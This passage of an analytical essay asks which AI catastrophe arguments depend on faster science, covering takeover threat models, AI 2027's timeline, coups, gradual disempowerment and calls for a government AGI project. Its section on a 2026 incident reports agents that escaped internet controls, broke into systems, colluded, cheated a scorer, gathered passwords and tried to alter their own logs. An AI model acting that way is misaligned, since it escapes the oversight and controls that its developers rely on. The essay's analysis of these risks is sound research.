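Carlsmith relies instead on the claim that dangerous AI could be very useful. He imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees much cleverer than people and reward them with food and entertainment for intellectual work. The chimps can design vaccines, plan election campaigns and work out military strategies, but they don't care about helping humans and would seize power if it got them more food. Carlsmith thinks many people would use them anyway, because those who refused would lose elections and fall behind their rivals. If science kept its present speed, the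 chimps would produce fewer cures, which would remove one temptation to use them, but people would still want their help to win elections and wars.

The speed of science matters most for the fifth premise. An AI seeking power could use money, computer chips, hacking and hired workers, all of which exist already. But Carlsmith adds that it could control automated factories, laboratories and weapons more easily than ones that need human workers. An industrial explosion would supply many more of these. Without one, AI would depend on people for longer, and people could stop cooperating. If the lack of an industrial explosion halved the probability of the fifth premise, from 40 to 20 percent, Carlsmith's original total would fall from about 5 percent to 2.6 percent, which is still alarming.

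### Would superintelligence need new inventions?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, are far more confident than Carlsmith. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. Developers train AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well, without understanding what goals it has picked up. Yudkowsky and Soares think those goals would almost certainly differ from human ones, and that a superintelligence would then take the resources people need to live.

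They also think superintelligence would win, both because it would be far better than people at planning, predicting and persuading, and because it would invent technology people couldn't foresee, much as the Aztecs couldn't foresee Spanish guns. Yudkowsky often compares the contest to a chess game against a strong program, in which a beginner can predict that they will lose but not which moves will beat them. This comparison supports only the first reason, since the program wins with the same pieces as its opponent.

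The claim about capability holds even under the strict version of the test, although superintelligence might come later. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know when it will arrive. The claim about inventions mostly fails, because a new weapon would take as long to develop as it does now. Superintelligence would then have to win mainly with technology that already exists or nearly exists, which may be enough. In the book's story, an AI named Sable escapes its developer's control, gets money, and uses people to spread an engineered virus that causes cancer. Society then relies on AI more and more to cope with the disease. The virus is a new invention, but making one like it probably wouldn't take a century of progress.

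Killing everyone would be harder than taking control. Without people, AI would need robots to run power stations, mines and chip factories, and at the present pace of robotics, such robots could be decades away. Until then, a patient AI would have a reason to keep people alive and working. Fast invention therefore matters much more to the prediction that everyone dies soon after someone builds superintelligence than to the prediction that humans lose control.

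Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that developers get only one real try, because nobody could repair an AI that had already taken over. Slower AI research would give developers more practice on weaker systems. But a weak AI might behave well only because it had no chance of taking over, so Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that what works on weak systems would work on superintelligence. How much a slowdown would help depends largely on whether they are right.

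### How AI 2027 uses speed

Speed is essential to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. A fictional American company automates coding in early 2027, then AI research, and has superintelligence by December. Staff find signs that their AI is misaligned, but a Chinese competitor is only months behind. In one of two endings, the company keeps using the AI, which designs a successor loyal to it. The successor wins the government's trust, directs the building of robot factories, and kills humanity with biological weapons in 2030.

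The title *AI 2027* suggests more confidence in that year than its authors had. According to *Comments on AI 2027*, each author thought 2027 was roughly the most likely year for AI to overtake the best human coders, but Kokotajlo's median was early 2028.

Steve Newman explains the forecast behind the scenario in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. The forecasters estimated how long each step to superintelligence would take if humans did all the research without additional chips. They then estimated how much AI would speed up the work:

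| Step | Time with human researchers only | Speed-up at the start |
|---|---|---|
| From superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5x |
| From there to an AI vastly better than any human at AI research | 19 years | 25x |
| From there to superintelligence | 95 years | 250x |

The three steps would take about 117 years with humans alone. Dividing each step's time by its speed-up reduces the total to about 22 months. If the speed-up also rises smoothly within each step until it reaches the forecast's final figure of 2,000x, the total is nine or ten months. That matches the scenario, which goes from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to superintelligence in December.

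*AI 2027* therefore fails the strict version of the test. If AI research never sped up, these figures would put superintelligence in about 2144. That date is illustrative, since extra chips would bring it forward and Newman warns that adding medians isn't strictly valid. But the scenario mostly passes the mild version. In it, one company develops superintelligence in its data centres, so slow progress in medicine or materials wouldn't delay it much. The robot factories and weapons would take longer. By then, though, the AI would already be running the company's research and advising the government, and it might be able to wait.

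### Objections to the timetable

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger and computational physicist titotal (2025) questioned the forecast of when AI would overtake human coders. Titotal objected especially to one of the forecasters' curves for the length of task AI can complete. On this curve, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation about computer speeds. If the first doubling took five months, AI could complete tasks of any length within 50 months, however short the tasks it started with.

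*The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic response to titotal, also calls this curve unjustified. Its author had tried out the forecasters' code and set the chance of such growth to about zero.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, released an updated model in June 2025. titotal thought it addressed some of the objections but did not resolve most of them. The forecasters accepted that their model was imperfect but considered it the least bad one available, and said that publishing it let people like titotal check their reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

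titotal has the better of this argument, because a curve that reaches infinity in about four years needs a strong independent justification. But the criticism is about when AI will overtake human coders. If that happened in 2035 instead of 2027, the later steps could still take less than a year.

Newman's own objection applies to those later steps. It is an argument about bottlenecks, known in computer engineering as Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up all but 1 percent of AI research, the overall speed-up can't exceed 100x, far short of the 250x and 2,000x in the forecast. Newman points out that AI research includes collecting data, designing tests and managing training runs as well as writing code, and that AI may be bad at some of these.

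Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that Newman had misunderstood the steps. A superhuman AI researcher, as the forecasters define it, can do the whole job of the best human researcher about 30 times as fast, so no slow human task would be left to hold up the research. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman withdrew the objection, but added that AI this versatile might take longer to build than he had assumed. People would also have to build the first one without the help of such an AI.

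Chips could still be a bottleneck, because even perfect researchers have to wait for experiments to run. Greenblatt thinks that choosing experiments much better could make the same chips more than 100 times as useful. He guesses that the best employees at AI companies use chips about ten times as well as the median employee, and imagines an AI that is ahead of the best by twice that gap, or a factor of 100. Nobody has observed ability anywhere near that level. Choosing experiments was also among the weakest skills of the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' 2026 study. Greenblatt suspects that the forecast overestimates both how much AI would speed up research and how long humans would take without it. On balance, he expects somewhat slower progress than the scenario describes.

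### What if AI takes over slowly?

Humans could also lose control without any sudden jump in AI, as Paul Christiano described in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. AI is easiest to train on goals that people can measure, and these often differ from what people want. A police force might want less crime but train its AI to reduce reported crime, which the AI could do by discouraging victims from coming forward. At first people would notice and correct such mistakes. As AI came to run more of the economy, people would understand less of what it was doing, and they would gradually lose control even though the measurements still looked fine.

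In the second half of the essay, some AI systems develop a tendency to seek influence. They behave well while they are weak because that helps them gain more influence. Then a war or some other shock causes many systems to fail at once, and people can't regain control. This scenario doesn't require new science or even a speed-up in AI research, but it does require AI to spread through the economy. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that this spread takes decades, this kind of failure would take decades too.

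Slower progress would give people more time to notice problems and fix them. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher whom Carlsmith quotes, argued in 2020 that if AI improves gradually, people should see clear signs of misalignment well before it becomes catastrophic, and presumably won't keep building systems that show them. Carlsmith agrees that early warnings are valuable but thinks Garfinkel is too optimistic. If developers penalise an AI for lying, for example, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting when they would get caught, so the warnings could stop while the problem remained. Some companies might also carry on despite the warnings, for profit or for fear of their rivals. Carlsmith notes that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and that climate change was still getting worse more than 30 years after they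 began to agree on it.

### The Hugging Face incident

A serious warning came in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' ability to attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), without any human telling them to, the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

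METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it.

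Carlsmith had listed breaking out of contained environments and gaining unauthorised access among the warning signs he expected from early power-seeking AI. OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group. This is a small example of what worries Carlsmith, since such resources help with almost any goal. It happened when there was little sign that science as a whole was speeding up, so unauthorised behaviour by AI doesn't depend on rapid scientific progress. Fast improvement in AI probably contributed, because OpenAI says its models can now find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems.

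The incident also supports Carlsmith's doubts about warnings. In late May, more than six weeks before the attack, an OpenAI team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI says that monitoring it already used elsewhere, but not on these tests, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach.

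The incident is much weaker evidence that AI wants power over people. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, writes that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents refused to join in because they thought the attack was wrong. OpenAI had also given the models fewer safeguards than its public products have. It later found that the ordinary ChatGPT setup could make such break-ins over 100 times less likely. METR's findings are also limited, because its team spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the records.

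To turn an incident like this into a takeover, AI systems would have to keep copies of themselves running unnoticed, defeat the company's monitoring, and remain in place while people gave them more and more control. The agents in July looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, but mainly to fool the scorer. OpenAI began shutting down the tests the same day a security alert led it to investigate.

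## Which other catastrophe arguments depend on it?

Most of the case for AI takeover would still hold if science kept its present speed. Arguments about the other catastrophes that writers on AI risk describe vary in how much they depend on faster science. Most arguments about AI replacing people would also hold without it, because they require capable AI but few new discoveries. But most arguments about technologies that nobody has invented yet depend on faster science, at least as warnings about the next decade or two.

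The table uses the mild version of the test, in which AI can still improve quickly but the rest of science can't.

| Argument | What it needs | What survives at present speed |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers use AI to make a known biological weapon | AI that can guide people through laboratory work | Nearly all of it |
| Attackers use AI to invent a worse one | Fast progress in biology | Little for now |
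| A small group seizes power with AI | AI that can replace soldiers and officials | Most of it, except armies built from nothing |
| People gradually lose influence to AI | AI that does most jobs more cheaply than people | Nearly all of it |
| Machines that build atom by atom make weapons cheap | A technology that doesn't exist | Little for now |
| Nuclear arsenals become vastly larger | An industrial explosion | The danger from existing arsenals |
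| One country claims most resources in space | Cheap spaceflight and robot industry | A slower contest, with more time for treaties |
| Someone discovers a technology that wrecks civilisation | An unlucky discovery | The long-term worry, without the urgency |
| A regime makes its values permanent | Loyal AI, and perhaps ways to alter minds | The part that uses loyal AI |
| Society mishandles AI systems that may be conscious | Serious doubt about whether AI can suffer | The question about AI, but not about copied human brains |

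An argument that passes doesn't rely on the acceleration claim, but it may still be wrong for other reasons.

### Biological weapons

AI could help attackers use methods that scientists already know, or invent a disease worse than any that exists. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mainly covers invention, and warns of engineered germs far deadlier than the Black Death. Inventing one would take rounds of experiments, so it would remain slow at the present speed of biology. Help with known methods requires no new science, because AI only has to pass on what experts already know.

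The best evidence on that kind of help comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Each person worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. About half could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The others had the internet but no AI.

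Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be chance. At growing cells, 69 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without it, though chance could explain that too. People with AI also tended to get further through each task before they stopped. Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have helped a little or not at all, but it probably didn't triple the chance of success. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because people learn to handle cells more easily by watching someone do it.

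The trial was less informative than its designers had hoped. They had expected about 19 percent of people without AI to finish the core tasks, and 40 percent of people with it. So few finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by AI companies, helped pay for the trial but had no authority over its design. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

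The result is also hard to apply to a real attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks, so a real novice would have a harder time. But a trained biologist could spot a model's mistakes and might get much more out of it. The models tested are also more than a year old. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make fewer errors, and warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. AI companies still describe biological misuse as one of the most important emerging risks.

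The main objection to this argument is that attackers fail for reasons other than a lack of information. They also need practical skill, equipment and materials, and very few people who have all of these want to kill large numbers of strangers. The trial supports the point about practical skill, at least for novices using mid-2025 models. The argument from known methods therefore doesn't depend on faster science, but it does depend on either AI that teaches laboratory work much better than those models did or attackers who are already well trained.

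### Seizing power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, starts from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the ministries, and they can refuse. In August 1991, for example, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, but special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI did the soldiers' and officials' work, a would-be dictator would no longer need their cooperation.

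Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a few people could use AI to seize power. A head of state could insist that AI in the army and civil service obey him personally, even when he breaks the law. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model, and that loyalty would spread as governments and armies adopted the model. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack and persuade better than anyone who tried to stop them.

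The argument that AI could enable a coup doesn't require new science outside AI. AI would have to be good enough to replace the people whose cooperation the plotters need, but that could happen while medicine and physics advance at today's pace. The plotters might not need many robots either, because small forces have carried out many coups while the rest of the army waited to see who would win.

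The speed of AI research matters most when a few people keep the best AI for themselves. If research sped up sharply, a company a few months ahead of its rivals could briefly have far more capable systems than anyone else, whereas at the present speed the same lead would give it a much smaller advantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine a company that builds an automated army from nothing, which would probably require an industrial explosion.

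But a plotter still needs people's cooperation before the AI is in place. Generals, legislators and engineers would have to accept AI that obeys one person, knowing that he could use it against them. They could demand AI that refuses illegal orders, and such AI might protect a democracy better than frightened conscripts would. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident refused to join the attack, although hundreds of others took part.

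This is a good reply to the scenario where a leader openly demands personal loyalty. It is weaker against a secret loyalty, since nobody would knowingly approve one, though it is unclear whether anyone could hide one from careful inspectors. And once AI has seized a country for the plotter, he may have no way to stop it from keeping the country for itself.

### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without a coup or any sudden jump in AI. It says institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. Unhappy people can strike, shop elsewhere or refuse to fight, but these threats become much weaker if AI does the work and fights the wars. Countries that live on oil money are a partial precedent, because their governments depend less on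 taxing citizens and often give them less say.

Each step can look sensible to the people who take it. A company replaces its managers with AI because its competitors have done so. It then lobbies for rules that favour automation, and the government agrees because it relies on the company's taxes. Meanwhile AI produces more of what people read and watch, so it influences what they think about these changes. In this account each system might do exactly what its owner asked, whereas Christiano's account of slow failure depends on AI learning the wrong goals.

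The argument depends on AI, and eventually robots, being able to replace most workers at a lower cost. It doesn't depend on a century of discoveries, because a system can replace an accountant or a tax inspector without inventing anything. How fast society adopts AI matters much more, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people would fight back. He says the scenario includes feedback that makes things worse, such as lobbying, but leaves out feedback that would slow the process down. People who believe they are about to lose their jobs or their say in politics may organise long before that happens, whether or not they are right about AI. Jedlička thinks this could cause major conflict even before very advanced AI arrives. Such resistance makes it less likely that people would gradually lose power without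 a fight, but it doesn't show that those who resist would win.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, makes the more practical reply that people will still be able to vote, so they could ban AI from critical sectors or let AI-run companies grow only if they have a good record. To answer this reply, the argument must meet a condition set out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic way of getting it back. Relying on AI, or handing it some decisions for a while, isn't enough. But people could also keep formal authority that no longer has any effect. The British tax office, for example, still collects money in the King's name, although he has no say in how the government spends it.

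The British example also supports the critics, because English kings noticed that they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed, and Parliament drove out James II. If people lose control to AI in the same way, there will be open fights, and humans could win some of them.

Ownership is a more serious problem for the argument. If AI does what its owners want, they should end up richer and more powerful, with a strong incentive to stay that way. That would give a few people enormous power, which is dangerous but doesn't disempower everyone. Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion requires the owners to lose control too. They might, if competition forced them to leave every important decision to AI and they no longer understood what it was doing. But a shareholder whose AI explains the situation honestly could still tell it to stop. This part of the argument therefore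 seems to depend on either AI misleading its owners or owners being unable to agree to slow down together.

### Discoveries that would have to come soon

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people would face many grand challenges even without an intelligence explosion, but they argue that an explosion would make distant problems urgent. If science continues at its present speed, some of those problems will remain distant.

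The clearest case is atomically precise manufacturing, which means building objects by guiding individual molecules into place. In principle, it could lead to a printer that makes almost any stable structure. Such a printer could make medicines and computer chips, but also weapons, cheaply and in secret. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that living cells already build proteins with molecular machines, so some version of the technology must be possible. But cells make a limited range of materials under particular conditions, so they don't show that anyone can build a general-purpose printer. Without a large acceleration, this danger is probably decades away, if it ever comes.

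Vastly larger nuclear arsenals would require more factories but no new physics. The destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s, and MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that an industrial explosion could bring another huge increase. They think today's arsenals probably couldn't cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, but that much larger ones could. Some climate scientists are more worried than they are about today's arsenals. Industrial capacity isn't what limits the number of warheads now. The world had about 70,000 in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 today, although its economy has grown several times larger. A huge industrial base would make enormous arsenals affordable, but governments would still have to choose to build them.

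The argument about resources in space also depends on timing. Only about two billionths of the Sun's output reaches Earth, so a country that built the first large industry beyond Earth could eventually dwarf all the others without going to war. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to Russia, which used better military technology to expand its territory about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and is still powerful partly because of that land. But a claim to an asteroid is worth little until someone can mine it, and at the present pace of progress, rivals would have decades to object, negotiate or build their own spacecraft.

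Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is more general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixture of good and harm). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials. Physicists couldn't have known in advance that making one would be so difficult, and if they had published an easy method, nobody could have withdrawn it. He concludes that if technology keeps advancing, it will probably reach a point where devastation is almost certain unless the world becomes much better at policing and global cooperation.

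Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually produce a technology that devastates civilization by default, but he sets no date for it. If AI compressed a century of inventions into a decade, any such technology among them would arrive within ten years instead of a hundred. The acceleration claim therefore gives the hypothesis its urgency, but whether such a technology is possible doesn't depend on how fast we invent things.

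Nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball. Our survival so far is weak evidence that it doesn't, since a civilisation destroyed by one wouldn't be around to discuss it. Bostrom's remedy is also risky, because policing good enough to stop every individual from using a black-ball technology could require surveillance of almost everyone, which a dictatorship could use to stay in power permanently.

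### Lock-in and digital minds

The argument about value lock-in depends only partly on this claim, because only some of the methods a regime could use to make its values permanent need faster science. The regime would need supporters who never stopped being loyal, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could provide them because a regime could store and copy an AI's values exactly. AI can also search surveillance video for dissidents. Both methods could work even if fields other than AI kept advancing at their present speed.

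Other routes to lock-in would need much more progress. Parents who wanted to set their children's beliefs directly would need great advances in neuroscience. A country that wanted to become a world government by force would probably have to outgrow all the others combined, which could require an industrial explosion. Countries might also create a world government by agreement, but they would have less reason to do so if technology weren't changing so fast.

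The comparison with scripture and constitutions also suggests an objection to the claim of permanent lock-in. People have copied some texts faithfully for centuries while changing their minds about what the texts require. AI with fixed values would also have to decide what those values meant in situations its makers never imagined. If it interpreted them too rigidly, it might lose to a more flexible rival. A regime might therefore eventually end, even if it lasted far longer than any dictatorship in history and was terrible for the people who lived under it.

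Arguments about digital minds depend partly on faster progress. Some digital minds might be ordinary AI systems, which companies already build in large numbers. Others might be software copies of human brains, like some of the digital people in Karnofsky's series, which would require far better brain science. If progress continued at its present speed, the treatment of AI systems could become an urgent issue while copied people remained a distant possibility.

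Nobody knows what makes a being conscious, so companies could create huge numbers of AI systems without knowing whether any of them can suffer. We may not be able to tell from their behaviour. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect customers to want AI companions that seem to have feelings, whether or not they do. Companies also have a reason to train AI to deny being conscious, or to say that it likes serving people, whether or not that is true. Faster science could make the problem worse by producing many new kinds of AI before anyone had agreed on rules, but it could also help if it led to a good theory of consciousness.

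One objection is that AI systems may feel nothing, in which case protecting them would burden people and benefit nobody. Giving them rights could also be dangerous, even if some of them are conscious. Systems that can own property and make contracts would be better able to take over, although they might have less reason to try if they could pursue their goals openly. Voting rights would pose an even harder problem, because giving each copy of an AI one vote would give most of the voting power to whichever system copied itself fastest.

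## Why did the claim lead some to call for a government AGI project?

Someone who expects AI to produce decades of new weapons within a few years may want their own government to get those weapons first. This is a military version of the competition frame that Karnofsky thought people would prefer for bad reasons. Aschenbrenner, who later started a hedge fund that bets on AI, made the best-known case for this view in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would be running an AGI effort, which he calls "The Project", by 2027 or 2028. Five months after the essay came out, a commission that advises Congress recommended a similar effort.

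### Aschenbrenner's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Automated AI research compresses about ten years of progress in AI software into a year or less.
2. The resulting superintelligence compresses a century of military technology into less than a decade.
3. A country that gets superintelligence a few years before its rivals, or perhaps only months before, can defeat them.
4. Private companies can't stop rivals from stealing it.
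5. So the government has to take charge.

In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner argues for the first step. He estimates that by about 2027 there would be enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, while a leading AI company had a few hundred. Human researchers were making AI software about three times as efficient each year, which comes to a 100,000-fold gain over ten years. He thinks the automated researchers could make the same gain in one year.

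That would be ten times the usual speed from roughly a million times the research effort, and Aschenbrenner calls the estimate conservative. If overlap between researchers' work were the only limit, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation, a millionfold increase in effort would at first make progress more than 30,000 times as fast. Aschenbrenner expects far less because the researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments, which he considers the most important bottleneck.

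The best objection Aschenbrenner has heard came from a friend, James Bradbury. Universities employ tens of thousands of AI researchers, yet teams of perhaps a thousand people inside the companies make most of the important advances. Bradbury thinks this is because the academics don't have enough chips. Aschenbrenner replies that many academics work on the wrong problems, and that none of them can read every paper or think at 100 times human speed. He also reports that colleagues at AI labs thought they could save between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the computing power on most projects by avoiding bugs and pointless experiments. Their estimates are some evidence for a tenfold gain, but they come from informal conversations.

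He also gives a slower timetable, in which AI makes AI research 1.5 to 2 times as fast in 2026 or 2027, at least three times as fast a year later, and at least ten times as fast in 2028 or 2029. The gains technical workers reported in METR's survey would fit the first stage, but they don't show that the later stages will follow.

For the second step, Aschenbrenner imagines a billion superintelligent scientists and engineers. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, he imagines the 20th century's progress happening in about a decade. On his timeline, armies would go from horses and rifles to nuclear missiles in about four years. He doesn't expect a shortage of good robots to delay this by more than a few years, because he thinks robotics is now mostly a software problem.

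The last two steps of the argument are in *IV. The Project*. Aschenbrenner thinks a start-up has no hope of keeping out Chinese spies once stealing its models becomes their top priority. Proper security would require strict vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, and guarded data centres, and he doubts a company could manage this without help from the intelligence agencies. He also doesn't want a chief executive to control what he expects to be the most powerful weapon ever made.

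Aschenbrenner insists that he is mainly predicting a government project, not recommending one. But he calls it the only sane option and wants it to start early, so readers can fairly treat his essay as a recommendation. His prediction is broad enough to cover both outright nationalisation and an arrangement like the Defense Department's with Boeing, in which a private company builds what the government orders.

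### The Commission's recommendation

The same proposal is the first of 32 recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. Congress set up the Commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. All 12 members approved the report, which asks Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defines AGI as AI "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, but adds that AGI would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which sounds more like superintelligence.

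The Commission proposes that Congress authorise and fund multiyear government contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also proposes that the secretary of defense give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which makes suppliers fill those orders before others. Neither measure deals with spies or misaligned AI, two of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for wanting government control. Together they look more like a very large subsidy with military priority than like government control.

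The Commission presents its evidence in the report's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*. It found that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, and that China was having "mixed success". It cited an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the best processors. It also described China's efforts to catch up, including a 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and more than $150 billion of state-led investment in chips since 2014.

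This is good evidence that China wants to compete in AI and that the United States had a lead worth protecting, but much weaker evidence for a crash programme. A country with a comfortable lead might do better to guard it than to start a race, unless AGI is close and the first country to get it wins. The Commission claims that whoever leads in key technologies will "tip the balance of power", especially where moving first brings an advantage. The case for a Manhattan Project also needs an argument like Aschenbrenner's about how large that advantage would be and how quickly it would come.

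### Does a research lead become a military lead?

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how decisive a technological lead can be. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the US-led coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the victory to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

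If technology advances ten times as fast as now, a lead of two or three years equals 20 to 30 years at the current pace, so Aschenbrenner's comparison with the coalition's lead over Iraq holds for a lead of that length. A six-month lead would equal only five years. For six months to match the coalition's lead, military technology would have to advance 40 to 60 times as fast as now, much faster than a century of progress in a decade. Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive therefore needs other support. He suggests that those months might separate human-level AI from AI that can shut down an enemy's forces by hacking them.

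The Gulf War may also be a poor guide to a war between the United States and China. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) summarises the work of the military analyst Stephen Biddle, who argues that advanced weapons were so effective because the Iraqis made so many mistakes. Other analysts think the technology would have been enough even without those mistakes. If Biddle is right, a lead of 20 or 30 years might not bring such an easy victory over a competent opponent.

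New weapons also take a long time to change how wars go. Malkasian, a historian, notes that American bombing became more precise when laser-guided weapons arrived at the end of the Vietnam War. But air power didn't become decisive until the Gulf War almost two decades later, when the United States had many more of these weapons. Forces had to buy them in quantity and learn to use them, and faster research would have done little to speed up either.

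A delay like this can remove the leader's advantage if a rival builds faster, but not if the delay is the same length for everyone. Suppose the United States designs a new weapon a year before China does but needs five years to produce enough of them, while China needs only three. China would then have its weapons a year earlier. This worry is realistic because China builds quickly. Aschenbrenner himself points out that over the previous decade it had built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. In the working paper *Two Loops* (2026), the Commission's own researchers warn that China could gain an advantage from using AI throughout its factories even if export controls limit its access to chips. OpenAI notes in a paper on international security that broad technologies and long-run economic strength have often mattered more than any particular weapon.

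Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence would also run the factories. Robots would build more robots, and the leader in AI would soon outproduce everyone. His argument therefore depends on an industrial explosion as well as faster research, except for software weapons. Hacking is the strongest example of a quick military advantage because it needs no production line. But an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power by hacking would have to disable nearly every weapon on the first attempt. Aschenbrenner thinks huge numbers of mouse-sized drones could also find and sabotage nuclear forces. A few surviving missiles could still destroy several cities, so the leader would have to be extremely confident in untested technology before relying on it.

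### Would rivals wait?

If a lead in superintelligence is decisive, a country that is falling behind has a strong reason to act before the leader gets there. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner predicts "a big incentive" to disable enemy data centres while there is still time, and he expects the temptation to strike first to be tremendous. His solution is to get so far ahead that China gives up, and then to offer it a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. But China would receive that offer only after the most dangerous part of the race.

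*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is built around this problem. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then the head of the data company Scale AI. They agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could give one country power over all the others, so they oppose a Manhattan Project for AGI. They argue that a rival would see the project as an attempt to dominate it and would respond with sabotage, first through spies and cyberattacks and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. They call the resulting standoff, in which rivals can stop any country from getting superintelligence alone, "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction".

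But they do recommend that the United States make its own chips and drones, since a crisis over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. They also want all countries to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

This kind of deterrence would probably be less stable than the nuclear kind. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but a rival might not know that an intelligence explosion had begun inside a data centre until it was over. If the explosion took less than a year, as Aschenbrenner expects, a rival might have only a few months to notice it, agree on what it meant and respond. A cyberattack might only delay the project while engineers restored their backups. Each side could also mistake an ordinary breakdown for sabotage, or a large but harmless training run for an attempt at dominance. But these problems are at least as bad for Aschenbrenner's plan, which depends on China doing nothing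 while it falls behind.

### Would one project be safer?

Aschenbrenner thinks a single project would be safer as well as stronger. Competing companies can't easily slow down, whereas a merged project with a two-year lead could spend six months of it checking that its AI was safe. He expects everyone to rush if the lead is only two months. This is a serious argument for merging American efforts, but it assumes that the merger wouldn't make China speed up. If a public race to AGI led China to cut the lead from two years to two months, the project would lose the time for safety checks that justified creating it.

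The case for better security is strong, but it doesn't settle who should be in charge. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who spent a year studying how such a project might work, write in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American labs. They also warn that a national project would be hard to set up and secure. If it hired the same researchers, it would also take in any spies among them. Intelligence agencies could address much of Aschenbrenner's worry about theft by vetting staff and guarding data centres while the companies stayed separate.

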